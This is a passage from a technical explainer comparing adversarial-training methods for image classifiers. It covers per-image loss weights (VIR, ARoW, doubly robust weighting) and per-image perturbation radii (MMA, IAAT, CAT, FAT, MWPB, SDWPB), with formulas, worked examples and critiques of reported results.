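| C | 5.89 | 7.39 | 7.36 |

GAIR-MART uses GAIRAT's extreme weights. In AT, such a weight nearly removes A from training, but in MART A keeps half its loss, so the weight only changes the balance between the loss terms. The second logarithm still penalises the network for giving a wrong class too much probability on x', and the KL term still penalises differences between its predictions on x and x'.

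The two weights can differ because MART's is based on difficulty before the attack and MAIL's on difficulty after it. Suppose an image has a true-class probability of 0.90 before the attack and 0.10 after it. MART's factor is only 0.10, as for any easy image, so its KL term shrinks. The adversarial margin is probably well below zero, so MAIL-MART increases the weight on the image's boosted cross-entropy. Training on this image then puts more emphasis on predicting the correct label and little on keeping predictions consistent before and after the attack.

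The GAIRAT paper also tried replacing 1 − p_y(x) with ω in the KL term while leaving the boosted cross-entropy unweighted. This had little effect on a ResNet-18. The original MART experiments had found that removing 1 − p_y(x) reduced robustness, so together the results suggest that either weight works in the KL term. Weighting the cross-entropy did improve robustness. GAIR-MART, with weights applied from epoch 75 of 120, was more robust than MART under twenty-step PGD, with no loss of natural accuracy.

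### VIR: vulnerability before the attack and damage from it

GAIRAT and MAIL reduce each image to one measure of distance. Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, combine two. Their method, VIR, multiplies a score for the model's doubt about the natural image by a score for how much the attack changes its prediction:

w = a · exp(−g · p_y(x)) · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x')) + c

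Here a sets the scale, g controls how fast the weight falls as confidence rises, and c is a lower bound on the weight. The training step treats the KL divergence in this formula as a constant, so no gradient passes through it.

The argument for the first score is that networks are less confident about some classes than others, and adversarial training widens the gap. Cats and dogs, for example, share visual features, so a network is less confident about them than about ships. Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues cite an ordinary network with natural accuracies of about 89% on cats and 96% on ships, and an adversarially trained network of the same type with accuracies of only about 17% and 59% under PGD. The argument for the second score is that attacks remove different amounts of useful information from different images, and this difference can't be measured by confidence on the natural image.

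VIR-AT multiplies the cross-entropy on x' by w, with a = 7, g = 10 and c = 0.007. The weights for A, B and C are 0.007, 0.023 and 0.203, or 0.09, 0.29 and 2.61 when rescaled to average 1. The floor c gives A far more influence than it has under MAIL-AT, while B loses most of its weight because the exponential falls quickly.

Multiplying the two scores also means that VIR-AT gives stable mistakes less weight than MAIL-AT does. Suppose an image is mislabelled, and the network confidently predicts the same class, different from the label, before and after the attack. The KL divergence is close to zero, so VIR-AT gives the image little more than the minimum weight, whereas MAIL-AT would give it close to the maximum. VIR therefore gives little weight to some of the outliers that GAIRAT and MAIL emphasise, although Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues didn't design it for that purpose.

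The algorithm doesn't normalise the weights. When the computed weights replace the burn-in value of 1 at epoch 76, the average weight on these three images drops to 0.08. This weakens the training signal relative to weight decay, so VIR-AT may change the strength of regularisation as well as the balance between examples.

VIR-TRADES has the opposite problem, since its weights are all above 1. It applies w to the KL term, with a = 8, g = 3 and c = 1.6, which gives A, B and C weights of 1.73, 2.02 and 2.51. These are much closer together than in VIR-AT. With the method's β of 5, every image has an effective coefficient of at least 8 after burn-in, while the TRADES baselines used 4 on a ResNet-18 and 6 on a WideResNet-34-10. A fair test of the weighting would also need a TRADES model with a coefficient of about 10 for every image, since a larger β alone tends to make TRADES more robust.

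### ARoW: more consistency where the attack succeeds

ARoW (anti-robust weighted regularisation), the main method in Yang and colleagues' paper, also strengthens the TRADES penalty on vulnerable images. Unlike in VIR, its weight comes from a bound on the robust error. The derivation starts from the boundary error.

1. If x contributes to the boundary error, the model classifies x correctly and some copy in the ball incorrectly.
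2. On that copy the true class has lost, so its probability is at most one half.
3. The bound therefore needs to count only images whose prediction changes somewhere in the ball and whose true class has a probability below one half at the changed point.

TRADES counts every change in prediction, so the bound in step 3 is tighter. The bound equals the robust error when there are two classes, but with more classes it can still count an image that moves from one wrong class to another.

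To obtain a trainable loss, Yang and colleagues replace the condition on the probability with 2 · (1 − p_y(x')), which is at least 1 whenever the condition holds. They again use the KL divergence for the change of prediction. With the factor of 2 absorbed into β, the loss is

smoothed cross-entropy on x + β · (1 − p_y(x')) · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x'))

The smoothing moves a little of the label's probability to the other classes, because the weight works better when the network's probabilities are realistic.

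ARoW's weight differs from MART's only in using the model's confidence on x' instead of x. The weights for A, B and C are 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95, compared with 0.10, 0.55 and 0.80 in MART. The two weights differ most for images that the model classifies confidently before the attack but not after it. If the true-class probability falls from 0.90 to 0.10, ARoW's weight is 0.90 and MART's is 0.10. These images make up the boundary error, which the TRADES penalty is meant to reduce, so ARoW applies more of the penalty to the images it is meant for.

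The weight also reduces the flaw described earlier, in which TRADES pulls a correctly classified copy of a misclassified image back towards the mistake. If the model gives the true class a probability of 0.60 on that copy, ARoW applies only 40% of the penalty.

ARoW needs neither normalisation nor burn-in. Its training step differentiates the weight along with the rest of the loss, so the network can reduce the penalty by raising p_y(x'). This gives the label a direct influence on the adversarial example, which it lacks in TRADES. It adds an upward force on the true-class logit of the adversarial copy, and this force is weakest for the images that the network gets most badly wrong. With β = 6, the force is about 0.35 for A but only 0.06 for C.

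### Worst-case weights

The weights so far come from formulas that their inventors chose by hand or, for ARoW, from a bound. *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* introduces an opponent that chooses them. The attack picks the worst perturbation for each image, and the weights are then the worst possible distribution over the images. For M training images with adversarial losses L_i, they solve

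max over w of Σ_i w_i L_i − r · Σ_i w_i log(M w_i), with w_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i w_i = 1

Without the second sum, the opponent would put all the weight on the image with the largest loss. The second sum is the KL divergence between w and equal weights, so r sets the price of treating images unequally. Setting the derivative with respect to w_i to zero, subject to the weights adding up to 1, gives a closed formula:

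w_i = exp(L_i / r) / Σ_j exp(L_j / r)

A very large r gives every image equal weight, which reduces the method to AT, while a very small r puts nearly all the weight on the hardest image. For cross-entropy, exp(L_i / r) equals p_y(x') raised to the power −1/r, so with r = 1 the weight is inversely proportional to the true class's probability under attack. For A, B and C, those probabilities are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.05. After rescaling to average 1, the weights are 0.19, 0.56 and 2.25 with r = 1, and 0.63, 0.91 and 1.45 with r = 3.

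These weights have no upper plateau, unlike those in GAIRAT and MAIL. At r = 1, an image with a true-class probability of 0.001 gets fifty times C's weight. The method is therefore sensitive to wrong labels unless r is large. It also relies entirely on the size of the loss, which the GAIRAT paper rejected as a guide to importance in adversarial training.

The method is an example of bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem contains another, but it doesn't learn the weights through the lower problem. The lower problem is the attack. Substituting the formula for the weights leaves a single quantity for the upper problem to minimise:

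r · log( (1/M) · Σ_i exp(L_i / r) )

The average inside the logarithm runs over the whole training set, so estimating it from a small batch biases the gradient. The algorithm therefore keeps a running average of exp(L_i / r) across batches. The best perturbation also changes with the network's parameters, which ordinary adversarial training does not account for. The doubly robust method includes this dependence by adding a penalty that keeps the perturbation strictly inside the ball, where a formula gives how the perturbation responds to a change in the parameters.

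Under the paper's assumptions, the algorithm converges towards a point where the gradient is zero. One assumption is that the attack problem has a unique solution, which is doubtful for a neural network because Mądry and colleagues found many distant points with nearly equal losses around the same image. The theory also takes the weighted objective as given. It justifies the formula as the solution to a stated worst-case problem, but doesn't prove that solving this problem gives the highest robust accuracy on new images.

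### Adjusting the target by background bias

In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a different property of each image, namely how much its background influences the prediction. Their method, HICAT, can build on TRADES or MART. It leaves their losses unweighted and adds two terms, both controlled by a per-image score.

The added terms use a copy of the image altered to raise the probability the network assigns to the true class. Dong and colleagues had already used this kind of copy as a target for x'. Luo and colleagues found that the increase in probability often comes from the background. For example, the network might assign a higher probability to "ship" because it relies more on the water.

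To score an image, they cover the object with noise and compare a fixed classifier's confidence in the true class before and after. The score is close to 1 if covering the object lowers the confidence and close to −1 if it raises it. Intermediate values come from a small network that learns to predict the score, g, so that training doesn't have to repeat the test. HICAT then corrects the target logits:

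corrected logits = logits on the easier copy − ((1 − g) / 2) · logits on its background alone

The method subtracts 80% of the background's logits when g = −0.6 and 20% when g = 0.6. One added term pulls the prediction on x' towards the corrected target. The other encourages the easier copy's logits to differ in direction from those of its background. Only this second term has an explicit per-image weight, 1 − |g|, which is largest when g is near zero and the background's role is unclear.

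Luo and colleagues interpret a positive score as a sign that the background is helpful or neutral, but the test doesn't establish this, because covering the object usually lowers confidence even if the background is misleading. Testing whether the background helps also requires removing it and keeping the object. When they did this on ImageNet classes, accuracy fell for many classes but barely changed or even rose for others. A background can therefore help or mislead, but the score HICAT uses during training mainly measures whether the classifier needs the object.

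## How does radius weighting work?

Radius weighting changes the attack and leaves the loss unmultiplied. Training example i has its own radius ε_i, so the min-max objective becomes

min over θ of the average over i of [ max over x' in B(x_i, ε_i) of L(θ, x', y_i) ]

The methods differ in how they choose ε_i. Early methods attack each image during training and set its radius according to how large a perturbation the network can withstand. Friendly adversarial training gets a similar effect by stopping the attack early. MWPB and SDWPB, which Fakorede and colleagues proposed in 2024, compute the radius from the network's prediction on the natural image, without a search.

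### The case against a single radius

The usual radius of 8/255 may be too large for some images. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) shows a CIFAR-10 bird whose ball of that radius contains images of deer. A network that labels the whole ball "bird" will misclassify such deer images at test time. Other images keep their class well beyond 8/255, so training at that radius may leave the network less robust on them than it could be.

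*CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy example to show the damage caused by too large a radius. Two groups of points lie on either side of a straight line, each with a margin of 1.75. Adversarial training with a radius of 1 finds nearly the right line. With a radius of 4, no line can classify every perturbed point correctly, so training fits only some of them and the boundary is badly distorted.

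Training with too large a radius can lower robust accuracy on test images even when the network fits its training set. Cheng and colleagues trained a VGG-16 image network at radii of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and tested each version at 0.01. All three had robust accuracy above 99% on training images, but on test images it fell from 69.79% to 69.06% and then 66.04% as the training radius increased.

### MMA: training at the boundary

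*MMA Training* tries to increase each image's distance from misclassification, d, until it reaches a cap, d_max. The distance has no formula that a computer could differentiate, but the paper proves a way around this. If the network is smooth enough, the gradient of d with respect to the parameters is proportional to the gradient of the loss at the shortest successful perturbation, δ*. Reducing the loss at that one point therefore pushes the boundary away from the image. With the search for δ* described earlier, training uses these losses:

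| Natural image | Loss |
|---|---|
| Misclassified | Cross-entropy on x |
| Correct, d below d_max | 1/3 cross-entropy on x + 2/3 cross-entropy on x + δ* |
| Correct, d at or above d_max | 1/3 cross-entropy on x |

By the same analysis, AT with a fixed radius ε raises a lower bound on the distance d if ε is smaller than d. If ε is larger, AT reduces the loss at a point beyond the boundary, and the boundary may stay where it is or move closer to the image. In the experiment where AT left 37.8% of sampled training images within 0.05 of the boundary, MMA left 20.4%.

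On CIFAR-10, the MMA team tested its models with a combination of PGD and attacks transferred from other models.

| Training | Natural accuracy | Test radius 8/255 | Test radius 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT, ε = 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| AT, ε = 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% |
| MMA, d_max = 12/255 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 11.45% |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% |

AT at 24/255 learned almost nothing, since guessing gives 10%, while MMA still worked with an even higher cap because few images reach it. However, the gain at 8/255 is below one percentage point, and a TRADES model that the team downloaded scored 52.92%. MMA also loses more accuracy than AT under stronger attacks. In tests by Fakorede and colleagues on a WideResNet-34-10, MMA scored 57.12% under twenty-step PGD and 44.52% under AutoAttack, compared with 56.12% and 51.92% for AT.

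### IAAT: raising and lowering the radius

Instance adaptive adversarial training (IAAT), the method of Balaji and colleagues, keeps a radius in memory for every training image and revises it once per epoch:

1. Run PGD with a radius 1.9/255 above the stored one. If the attack fails, take this larger radius as the target.
2. If it succeeds, run PGD at the stored radius. If that attack fails, the target is the stored radius.
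3. If both attacks succeed, the target is 1.9/255 below the stored radius.
4. Move the stored radius one tenth of the way to the target.

A radius can therefore change by at most 0.19/255 per epoch, so it needs at least 11 epochs to grow from 8/255 to 10/255. Choosing the radius takes one or two PGD runs in addition to the one that produces the training example. Like MMA, IAAT trains on the natural version of any image that the network misclassifies.

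An untrained network classifies images at random, so nearly every attack succeeds and the radii would shrink toward zero. IAAT therefore begins training on CIFAR-10 with 5 or 10 epochs in which every image has a radius of 8/255. Afterwards the radii spread out, and their average settles near 11/255. Images with small radii tend to look ambiguous to people as well.

IAAT mainly improved natural accuracy. On a ResNet-18, natural accuracy rose from 83.20% with AT to 87.26%, while robust accuracy under 1,000-step PGD fell from 42.36% to 41.16%. Reducing the radius for every image would also raise natural accuracy, so Balaji and colleagues trained AT models at each radius from 1/255 to 8/255 for comparison. IAAT achieved a better combination of natural and robust accuracy than any of them. On a WideResNet-32-10, IAAT raised accuracy under 1,000-step PGD from 44.84% to 46.54% but lowered it under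 attacks transferred from another model, from 62.77% to 58.20%.

The trade-off was much larger on ImageNet, where the uniform radius was 16/255. A ResNet-50's natural accuracy rose from 50.99% to 62.71%, but its accuracy against attacks at 16/255 fell from 35.82% to 22.72%. Under attack, it was more accurate than the uniform-radius model only at 4/255 and 8/255.

### Customized Adversarial Training: a radius that only grows

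Customized Adversarial Training (CAT), the method of Cheng and colleagues, starts every image at a radius of zero. Each time an image comes up in training, PGD attacks it with a radius 0.005 (about 1.3/255) larger than the stored one. The larger radius replaces the stored one only if the attack fails. The same attack produces the training example, so the search requires no extra computation. The radius is capped at 8/255, which an image reaches after seven failed attacks.

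The stored radius never shrinks, so an image keeps a radius it once withstood even if the network later becomes vulnerable at that radius. Because of the cap, CAT can only weaken the usual attack, whereas IAAT strengthens it on easy images.

CAT also changes the label. Cheng and colleagues argue that if a perturbation moves an image exactly to the boundary between two classes, the ideal prediction is 50% for each. They therefore shift a share of the label's probability, equal to ten times the radius, to a random mixture of classes. At a radius of 8/255, this share is 31%.

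A wide residual network reportedly reached 93.48% natural accuracy and 73.38% under twenty-step PGD, compared with 58.56% for the best competing method. There are good reasons to doubt the 73.38% figure. The same network scored 61.88% against the Carlini–Wagner attack, and a second version, trained partly on that attack's loss, scored 71.67%. Cheng and colleagues also observe that accuracy becomes "quite flat" as the test radius grows towards 0.07, or 18/255. A larger radius should let the attack find more errors, so the flat curve suggests that its search has stalled. The strongest of the ten leaderboard models mentioned earlier, from a later generation, scored 70.69% under AutoAttack.

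However robust CAT really is, it provides little evidence that individual radii help on their own. On a VGG-16, Cheng and colleagues found that neither the adaptive radius nor the softened label alone improved robust accuracy much over AT, but the combination did.

### Friendly adversarial training: stopping early

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) keeps the radius unchanged and shortens the attack. Ten steps of PGD can move an image far into another class's region, where it mixes with natural images of that class and makes it hard to fit the network to both. Friendly adversarial training (FAT) instead looks for the adversarial example with the lowest loss among those that the network misclassifies with some confidence.

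In practice, PGD checks the prediction before every step. Once the network makes a mistake, the attack takes τ more steps and stops, where τ is usually between 0 and 3. If the network never makes a mistake, the attack runs to the end. For the three invented images, suppose the step size is 2/255 and τ = 1. The network classifies image A, the ship, correctly through all ten steps, so A receives the full attack. It misclassifies image B, the cat, after two steps, so the attack stops after three, at most 6/255 from the original. It misclassifies image C, the deer, from the start, so C moves by at most 2/255. With τ = 0, C would not move at all.

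Early stopping saves computation, and it automatically makes training harder as the network improves, because fooling the network on each image then takes more steps. It also allows a larger training radius. AT on a ResNet-18 failed when the radius exceeded about 0.06, while FAT with a small τ continued to work.

| Method | Network | Natural accuracy | Twenty-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT, 8/255 | WideResNet-32-10 | 87.30% | 45.80% |
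| FAT, 8/255 | WideResNet-32-10 | 89.34% | 46.13% |
| FAT, 16/255 | WideResNet-32-10 | 87.00% | 49.86% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 56.61% |
| FAT for TRADES, 8/255 | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.60% | 55.98% |
| FAT for TRADES, 16/255 | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.39% | 57.12% |

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also made a version for MART. All test attacks used a radius of 8/255. The 16/255 setting comes closest to the later radius-weighting rules, because it perturbs robust images by well over 8/255 but vulnerable ones still only slightly. It scored about four points higher than AT but only half a point higher than TRADES, and under the Carlini–Wagner attack it had no gain over TRADES (54.36% against 54.47%).

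### MWPB and SDWPB: a radius from one prediction

The margin-weighted perturbation budget (MWPB) and the standard-deviation-weighted perturbation budget (SDWPB) replace the search with a formula:

MWPB: ε_i = ε · exp(α · margin(x_i, y_i))

SDWPB: ε_i = ε · exp(α · d_std(x_i, y_i))

Here ε is 8/255, and d_std is the spread of the class probabilities around the true class's probability. The constant α sets the strength of the weighting. Fakorede and colleagues chose α by trial for each base method, to balance natural accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 they used the following values.

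| Rule | AT | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| MWPB | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| SDWPB | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

With the settings for AT, the three invented images receive these radii:

| Image | Probability margin | MWPB radius | d_std | SDWPB radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ship) | 0.85 | 13.1/255 | 0.84 | 13.5/255 |
| B (cat) | 0.05 | 8.2/255 | 0.39 | 10.2/255 |
| C (deer) | −0.40 | 6.3/255 | 0.20 | 9.1/255 |

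For example, the exponent for image A under MWPB is 0.58 × 0.85 = 0.493. Since exp(0.493) = 1.64, the radius is 1.64 × 8/255.

MWPB shrinks the ball around a misclassified image and enlarges it around a correctly classified one. Since the margin lies between −1 and 1, the radius for AT always falls between 4.5/255 and 14.3/255. On the CIFAR-10 training set, Fakorede and colleagues measured radii from 0.018 to 0.0552, or 4.6/255 to 14.1/255, which is almost the whole range.

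SDWPB never sets the radius below 8/255, because d_std cannot be negative. Its average radius on the three images is 10.9/255, compared with 9.2/255 for MWPB and 8/255 for AT. Some of its effect may therefore come from attacks that are stronger on average, and a fair test would compare it with an AT model trained at a uniformly larger radius. SDWPB also has the same weakness as d_std on confident mistakes. If the network gives all its probability to one wrong class, SDWPB sets the radius at 9.7/255, which is larger than image C's radius, while MWPB sets it at 4.5/255.

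Both rules differ from the earlier methods on misclassified images and on images the network classifies correctly with high confidence. MMA and IAAT are designed to keep the perturbed image near the decision boundary, and they don't perturb misclassified images. MWPB perturbs misclassified images with a radius of at least 4.5/255, and it gives high-confidence images a large radius without checking whether the network, or a person, would still recognise the result.

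### The training schedule

Large perturbations make the early part of training difficult, because gradients become small and the network can get stuck in a poor region. Fakorede and colleagues therefore train in two phases. For the first 80 of 110 epochs, every image has a radius of ε/2, or 4/255, and the PGD step size is 1/255. From epoch 81, each batch of 128 images goes through these steps:

1. Compute the class probabilities on the natural images, and from them each image's margin or d_std.
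2. Calculate ε_i from the formula.
3. Set the step size to ε_i/4, which is 3.3/255 for image A and 1.6/255 for image C under MWPB.
4. Add very faint Gaussian noise to the image and run PGD inside its own ball.
5. Update the network with the unweighted loss of AT, TRADES or MART.

Scaling the step size lets every attack cross from the centre of its ball to the edge in four steps. With a fixed step of 2/255, image A's attack would need seven. (The printed algorithm takes each step from the natural image and not from the current point, which would keep the attack within ε_i/4 of the original. This is presumably a misprint.)

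The extra computation is one evaluation of the network per image, far less than IAAT's additional attacks require. But the schedule complicates any comparison with AT. Individual radii apply only in the last 30 epochs, and the learning rate also falls to a tenth of its value around epoch 80, so the network changes less while those radii are in use. MWPB's smallest radius is also above 4/255, so every image gets a larger perturbation after the switch than before it. Image C's radius rises from 4/255 to 6.3/255, and image A's more than triples.

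Results in the MMA paper support starting with a small radius. An AT model trained with a radius of 24/255 failed, but the same network reached 58.36% natural accuracy and 41.13% accuracy under attack at 8/255 when the radius grew steadily from zero over 50 epochs. Fakorede and colleagues found that the first phase of their method mainly protects natural accuracy. Training an AT model at 4/255 for 80 epochs and then at a uniform 8/255 would separate the effect of the schedule from that of the individual radii.

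### Does a higher loss mean a larger gradient?

Fakorede and colleagues justify the rules with two theorems. According to Theorem 1, when two natural images are attacked with the same radius, the one with the higher natural loss also has the higher adversarial loss, and its loss rises by more during the attack.

The proof approximates the loss around each image by a straight line. Under the maximum norm, the attack then raises the loss by

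ε · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

where ‖∇ₓL‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient over all pixel values. With equal radii, the image with the larger gradient suffers the larger rise. The proof still needs a link between loss and gradient, and it takes one from a paper on a different problem, stating that a higher loss always means a larger gradient with respect to the pixels.

The cited source doesn't prove this. *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (Katharopoulos and Fleuret, 2017) aims to speed up ordinary training by selecting the examples that would change the parameters most. Its lemma concerns the gradient with respect to the network's outputs, which for cross-entropy is −1/p_y and does grow in size with the loss. But the pixel gradient also depends on how strongly the outputs respond to the pixels, which varies from image to image.

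Katharopoulos and Fleuret handled the same gap between outputs and parameters with a single constant that limits how sensitive any output can be. This gives an upper bound on each gradient but doesn't preserve the gradients' order. In their measurements on a language dataset, some examples had a high loss but a very small parameter gradient.

A network with a single input value provides a counterexample to the theorem. Suppose there are two classes, and let z be the logit of the true class minus that of the other, so that the loss is log(1 + exp(−z)). Let z equal 0.2 at the input 0.2, with a slope of 1 around that point, and equal 2 at the input 0.7, with a slope of 100 around that point. A ReLU network can represent any such piecewise linear function. The attack has a radius of 0.03 and moves each input in the direction that lowers z.

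| Input | Natural z | z after attack | Natural loss | Adversarial loss | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.598 | 0.612 | 0.014 |
| 0.7 | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0.127 | 1.313 | 1.186 |

The input at 0.2 has the higher natural loss, but the attack barely raises it. The network classifies the input at 0.7 with 88% confidence, but the attack makes it misclassify that input. Both conclusions of Theorem 1 are false here. These are exact losses at the worst points, so the straight-line approximation is not the cause.

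The theorem is more plausible as a tendency. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the true class's logit has magnitude 1 − p_y(x), which is small when the network assigns the true class a high probability, and in most robust networks the logit gap ranks images by distance fairly well. But the tendency would have to be measured on the training images, and sensitivity to the pixels could be measured directly with one gradient per image.

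Even if Theorem 1 were correct, it would not lead to MWPB's formula. To make the loss rise equally on all images under the straight-line approximation, each radius should be inversely proportional to the size of the image's gradient. If pixels affected the logits of A, B and C equally strongly, the gradients would be roughly proportional to 1 − p_y(x), which is 0.10, 0.55 and 0.80. Image A would then need a radius eight times C's, but MWPB makes it only about twice as large. The exponential is a reasonable guess, and Fakorede and colleagues tuned its strength by experiment.

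### What a larger ball guarantees

The maximum loss in the ball cannot fall as the radius grows, and it stays the same if the highest-loss point in the larger ball already lies inside the smaller one. Theorem 2 states that the maximum increases with the radius, but its proof again uses the straight-line approximation, which gives a strict increase only where the gradient isn't zero. PGD may also find a lower loss in a larger ball if it searches the extra space badly.

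This holds for every image, so it cannot show which images should have larger radii. Combined with Theorem 1, it could support the opposite rule. If vulnerable images have larger gradients, one extra pixel level of radius raises their loss the most, so a trainer who only wanted the hardest adversarial examples would give them the largest radii. MWPB instead aims to stop easy images from producing attacks too weak for the network to learn from. That aim is sensible given the link between small-loss images and robust overfitting, but neither theorem shows that pursuing it improves robustness on new images.

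### Radii drawn at random

Radii can also vary without any reference to the images. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, draw each radius at random during training, because a defender seldom knows how strong an attack will be:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) and over ε drawn from P of [ max over x' in B(x, ε) of L(θ, x', y, ε) ]

In the experiments, the distribution P covers the radii 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, with extra probability on zero. The loss depends on the radius ε because the network receives ε as an input. A small added module, which increases the parameter count by 4.6%, turns ε into a scale and a shift for the network's internal features, so one network can behave differently at different radii.

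Hou and Liu also trained an ordinary ResNet-18 with uniformly random radii and no such input. The table compares its CIFAR-10 accuracy with that of AT and their own network, with twenty-step PGD as the attack.

| Training | Natural accuracy | Test radius 4/255 | Test radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT, ε = 4/255 | 88.51% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| AT, ε = 8/255 | 84.07% | 65.71% | 43.10% |
| AT, random ε | 87.59% | 67.01% | 39.21% |
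| Hou and Liu, told that ε = 8/255 | 87.44% | 69.80% | 45.16% |
| Hou and Liu, told the true ε | 93.85% | 66.36% | 45.16% |

Random radii alone gave a compromise between AT at 4/255 and AT at 8/255, and did slightly better than both at a test radius of 4/255. A useful control for MWPB would therefore be to shuffle its radii among the images. This would keep the same mixture of radii but remove the connection between an image's radius and its vulnerability, so any remaining gain could not come from that connection.

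The last row assumes that the network is told how strong the attack is, which a real defender could not know. The row above it is the fairer comparison, and there the network still beats AT trained at 8/255 in every column. But on Tiny-ImageNet, with a WideResNet-28-10, Hou and Liu's network scored 21.82% at a test radius of 8/255 even when told the true radius, while AT trained at 8/255 scored 39.61%.

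## What changes when radius weighting is added to AT, TRADES or MART?

MWPB and SDWPB leave the loss formulas of AT, TRADES and MART unchanged, but the same change in radius affects each loss differently. If a small radius grows by 10%, the loss that the attack adds in AT grows by about 10%, while the KL term in TRADES grows by about 21%. MART contains both kinds of term, and it multiplies its KL term by 1 − p_y(x), which is largest for the images whose radius MWPB reduces.

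Fakorede and colleagues do not derive these differences, but they follow from the definitions of the losses.

### From radius to loss

Let r_i = ε_i/ε be the factor by which a rule scales the radius of image i. Under MWPB, r_i = exp(α · margin). In AT, the straight-line approximation gives the loss after the attack as

L(x') ≈ L(x) + r_i · ε · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

The radius multiplies only the second part, which the attack adds. A misclassified image keeps its natural loss L(x) however small its ball becomes.

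The KL term in TRADES is zero when x' = x and can never be negative. The natural image is therefore a minimum, where the slope is zero too, and the first part that remains is quadratic:

KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) ≈ ½ · δᵀFδ

Here δ is the perturbation, and the matrix F describes how strongly the pixel values affect the predicted probabilities. Scaling every permitted δ by r_i multiplies this expression, and therefore its largest value in the ball, by r_i². Under MWPB, that factor is exp(2α · margin).

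For small radii, MWPB-TRADES is equivalent to TRADES with the same radius for every image but a separate coefficient, β · exp(2α · margin), on each image's regularization term. MAIL-TRADES also weights this term, but it gives more weight to vulnerable images than to robust ones, the opposite of MWPB.

The table gives the multipliers for the three invented images at the CIFAR-10 settings (α = 0.58 for AT, 0.42 for TRADES and 0.55 for MART).

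| Image | Loss added by the attack in AT | KL term in TRADES | Loss added to MART's boosted cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ship) | 1.64 | 2.04 | 1.60 |
| B (cat) | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| C (deer) | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

In AT, MWPB raises the ship's total loss from 0.51 to 0.77 and lowers the deer's from 3.00 to 2.71. The deer's loss is still larger, but it is now 3.5 times the ship's instead of 5.9 times, so MWPB weakens AT's built-in emphasis on failures.

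These small-radius rules are only rough at 8/255. If each logit changes in proportion to the radius, the attack on the ship in AT adds 2.7 times as much loss as before, well above the predicted 1.64, and the larger attack makes the model misclassify the ship. Under the same assumption, the ship's KL term in TRADES grows by a factor of 2.5, and the deer's shrinks to 0.74 of its former size. The approximation works well for the deer but understates the change for the ship, because cross-entropy rises faster as the model becomes less confident in the correct class.

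Measurements on real networks give mixed evidence on whether loss rises in proportion to the radius. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), which introduces a method for training at radii up to 16/255, reports that its own model's cross-entropy rose linearly with the radius of a one-step attack. Li and Spratling (2025), in *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness*, measured the rise in loss for each image on a ResNet-18 trained with AT. For the tenth of training images with the smallest rises, the average rise was negative by the end of training. The attack had lowered their loss on average, so a proportional rule does not describe them.

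Li and Spratling also found that about half of the training images kept their predicted class when the perturbation doubled in length in the same direction. MWPB enlarges a radius by at most a factor of 1.8 on CIFAR-10, so many easy images would keep their predicted class even under the enlarged attack, unless PGD finds a better direction in the larger ball.

If TRADES responds to the square of the radius, it should need a gentler rule than AT, and the values of α that Fakorede and colleagues chose are consistent with this. For MWPB, they used 0.50 for AT, 0.15 for TRADES and 0.60 for MART on SVHN, and 0.55, 0.40 and 0.70 on Tiny ImageNet. This is weak support, though, because on CIFAR-10 the accuracy of MWPB-TRADES under AutoAttack stayed between 53.76% and 54.38% for every α from 0.1 to 0.85.

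### Opposite preferences in MART

MWPB turns the multiplier on MART's KL term into

(1 − p_y(x)) · exp(2α · margin)

| Image | MART | MWPB-MART, α = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| A (ship) | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| B (cat) | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| C (deer) | 0.80 | 0.52 |

The deer's multiplier was eight times the ship's and is now about twice the ship's. The cat, which the model barely distinguishes from a dog, now has the highest multiplier of the three.

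With only two classes, the margin is 2p_y(x) − 1, and the combined multiplier peaks at p_y(x) = 1 − 1/(4α). For α = 0.55, the peak is at a probability of 0.545, just on the correct side of the boundary. The multiplier is 0.33 for a completely confident mistake, 0.50 at the peak and 0.24 for an image with a true-class probability of 0.90. The combined multiplier therefore gives MART's consistency penalty the most weight on borderline images, although neither of its two factors does so alone.

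In MART, the label acts on the prediction for the natural image with a force proportional to the KL divergence, so this force also changes with the radius. For the ship, it rises from 0.13 to about 0.33. For the deer, it falls from 0.20 to about 0.13, which leaves even less force to correct the mistake.

### The reported gains

Fakorede and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 on SVHN and Tiny ImageNet. They averaged each result over three runs, with standard deviations below 0.3 percentage points. The base methods used the same learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and otherwise kept their published settings.

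On the ResNet-18, the radii of MWPB-TRADES ranged from 5.7/255 to 12.0/255 at the best epoch, a narrower range than the 4.6/255 to 14.1/255 of MWPB-AT. The paper gives 5.1/255 to 14.1/255 for MWPB-MART, but the formula's maximum is 13.9/255 at α = 0.55, so the upper figure must be an error or come from another setting. Under SDWPB, the smallest radii were about 8/255 for all three methods, and the largest were 14.5/255 for AT, 12.7/255 for TRADES and 12.4/255 for MART.

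These are the CIFAR-10 results for the WideResNet-34-10, all at a test radius of 8/255.

| Method | Natural accuracy | Twenty-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
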